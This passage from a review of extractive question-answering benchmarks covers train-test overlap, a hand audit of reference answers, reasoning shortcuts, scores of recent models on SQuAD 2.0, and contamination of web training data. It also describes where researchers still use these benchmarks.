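BART did no better overall than a program that only copies answers, and it got almost nothing right when the answer was new. Even the strongest system scored only half as high on entirely new questions as on recurring ones. Part of this drop occurs because common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to recur, so the entirely new questions have rarer and probably harder answers.

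The builders of all three datasets had divided the questions at random and removed only exact duplicates. Dividing by article, as SQuAD's builders did, should keep most questions from recurring, though common answers such as "Germany" can still appear in both the training and test sets. If a dataset is already divided at random, builders can label the recurring test questions and report a separate score for them, as Lewis and colleagues did.

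The problem is probably smaller when a system receives the article along with the question, because it can find a new answer by reading. Natural Questions tested copying programs on its own data, and the results suggest that the problem does not disappear.

### Auditing a sample by hand

Automatic tests can show whether a shortcut exists, but not what a careful reader has to do to answer the questions. For *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (2020), Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues examined 50 questions from each of six benchmarks: MS MARCO, HotpotQA, ReCoRD (fill-in-the-blank questions on news), MultiRC, NewsQA and DROP. They left out SQuAD because systems already outscored people on it. One researcher labelled all 300 questions, and a second checked a fifth of them.

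Schlegel and colleagues checked 50 questions from each benchmark and found many debatable reference answers, where the text contained another possible answer. These made up 34% of the answers in MS MARCO, 32% in NewsQA, 28% in MultiRC and 16% in HotpotQA, give or take about 13 percentage points. One NewsQA question asks where a person was killed in a storm. The reference answer is "Arkansas", but the article also names the county. They attribute such cases to annotation guides that do not specify how precise an answer should be, and to the rule that an answer must be a single span. They also found wrong answers. One question asks what a project costs, and the reference answer is $2.9 billion, although the article reports that the project has already cost $1.2 billion and will need at least $2.9 billion more.

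The audit also showed that benchmarks rarely require a kind of reasoning that their builders did not ask for. In DROP, 68% of questions require arithmetic, and in HotpotQA, 80% require operations such as combining or comparing facts. In the other benchmarks, only 6% to 8% of questions require these kinds of reasoning. Only MultiRC has questions about cause and effect (32% of its questions), and none of the benchmarks tests reasoning about time or space much.

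The passages also rarely contained small words that change the meaning of a sentence. Schlegel and colleagues give the example of a player who "scored" a 42-yard touchdown and "almost scored" a 50-yard one. A system that ignored "almost" would wrongly pick the 50-yard one as the longest touchdown. The only such change they found was negation, in 4% of the DROP and ReCoRD samples and 2% of the HotpotQA sample. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a system understands words like "almost".

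Finally, they measured how easily a program could find the sentences that contain the evidence. It used only five clues, such as the number of words a sentence shares with the question and whether any of those words occur nowhere else in the passage. Its F1 was 66 on DROP, 40 on MultiRC, 26 on both NewsQA and HotpotQA, and 11 on MS MARCO. For example, one HotpotQA question asks for the 2010 population of a city identified only by its distance and direction from an air force station. The reader is supposed to learn from one passage that the city is Smyrna and then find its population in another, but only one sentence mentions 2010, so a system can skip the first step.

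### Benchmarks with shortcuts can still be useful

Shortcuts weaken the claim that a high score demonstrates understanding, but a benchmark that contains them can still be useful for training. Systems will face questions that a model can already answer, and in the randomised study of adversarial questions, discarding such questions made the training data worse.

Training on SQuAD 2.0 still changes how recent models behave. Sekharan and colleagues trained three models on 87,000 of its questions. Llama 3 8B gave answers to 51% of the unanswerable questions in their test before training and 12% afterwards. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell from 29% to 5%. They measured this only on SQuAD 2.0, and the improvement may not carry over to other unanswerable questions, since BERT did poorly on simpler ones after the same kind of training.

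When a benchmark has shortcuts, developers learn more from a low score than from a high one. A system that cannot answer questions solvable by matching words and types cannot reliably find a fact in a paragraph, so developers can use SQuAD as a minimum requirement. A high score rules out little beyond this basic failure. Results on other kinds of text support this, since systems scored much lower on Amazon reviews than on SQuAD, though their ranking stayed nearly the same.

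### Scores of current models

SQuAD 2.0 can no longer rank the strongest models. After training on it, Llama 3.3 70B reached an exact match of 94.2 on the public development questions. The best system on the official ranking scored 90.9 and people scored 86.8, though both of those scores are from the hidden test set. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come close to the human score without such training, and stronger models have since appeared. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the scoring method. Sekharan and colleagues first scored both by exact match. They then had GPT-6 Luna rate the answers that failed, first on whether they meant the same as a reference answer and then on whether the passage supported them.

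| Scoring method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| With credit for the same meaning | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| With credit for support in the passage | 98.0 | 98.0 |

On answerable questions, Claude gave 888 answers that did not match a reference. The judge found 95.3% of them complete and supported by the passage, but only 35.5% equivalent to a reference answer. Most of the non-equivalent answers overlapped with the reference but omitted or added something substantive. The remaining differences between such models therefore mostly concern how much text an answer should include, which is a matter for the annotation guide. Sugawara and colleagues argue that a useful benchmark must be hard enough to separate current and near-future systems. SQuAD 2.0 no longer does this for leading models, though it still separates small ones.

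Extracting spans from harder texts remains difficult. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) tests systems that answer questions about research papers by quoting them word for word. On its 100 hand-annotated examples, the best system was a small model based on ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, and trained for the task. It had an F1 of 53.6, while the strongest large language model, GLM-5, scored 48.7. When a text was irrelevant to the question, the small model often returned nothing, while several of the large ones still picked out passages. The low scores may also reflect disagreement about how much text to highlight, since the boundaries of a relevant passage are less obvious than those of a name or a date.

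### Test passages in training data

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for exact strings and used it to look for benchmark items in 46 terabytes of the web text that language models learn from. They cut each test item into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word, and called an item contaminated if at least 80% of its pieces occurred in the collection. The table gives the share of contaminated items among 1,000 from SQuAD and 500 from CoQA, a benchmark of conversations about a text.

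| Text collection | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, with text up to 2020 | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| DCLM-baseline, with text up to 2022 | 40.1% | 18.4% |
| Common Crawl, first of two crawls in early 2025 | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Common Crawl, second crawl | 33.0% | 8.8% |

SQuAD's 40.1% was the highest share among the 24 benchmarks Xu and colleagues checked, but it does not mean that 40% of the answers have leaked. For reading-comprehension benchmarks, they searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages are Wikipedia paragraphs, which are likely to be on the web. Having seen a passage before also gives a system only a small advantage, because the system receives the passage during the test.

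The jump from 2.7% to 33.0% between two crawls taken within weeks of each other is more worrying. Scattered quotations from Wikipedia should produce similar shares in both. The jump would be easier to explain if the second crawl had picked up a few pages that reproduce many SQuAD passages, such as a copy of the dataset with its questions and answers. Searching for the questions as well would show whether this happened. The search also finds only identical text, so it misses passages with even small differences in wording or capitalisation.

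A tester can check whether a model relies on memory by changing a name or date in the passage and seeing whether the model's answer changes with it. A model that still gives the original answer is not taking its answer from the passage. Kaushik and Lipton's question-only test is less useful for this with today's models, because they may have learned the answer elsewhere without having seen the benchmark.

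### Where researchers still use these benchmarks

Researchers still use SQuAD to test small models and new techniques, and its age helps because many earlier results are available for comparison. *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) uses the 10,570 development questions of SQuAD 1.1 and the official scoring program to test the memory of small models. A model that succeeds on this test has kept the facts of a paragraph available, and for this purpose it matters little that the questions are easy.

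TyDi QA-WANA follows TyDi QA's approach and uses whole articles. Riley and colleagues present it as a test of whether a model can use a large amount of text. The model also has to recognise when an article does not contain the answer.

Researchers still use the multilingual benchmarks to compare languages. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores for OpenAI's models and older systems such as XLM-R on XQuAD, MLQA and the simplified version of TyDi QA. XLM-R's F1 on TyDi QA ranges from 31.9 to 77.4 across languages, though XQuAD and MLQA are better suited to such comparisons. Most of the world's languages appear in none of these three benchmarks, and their only extractive test may be one that a language model wrote, such as the sets that Smart generated for 306 languages.
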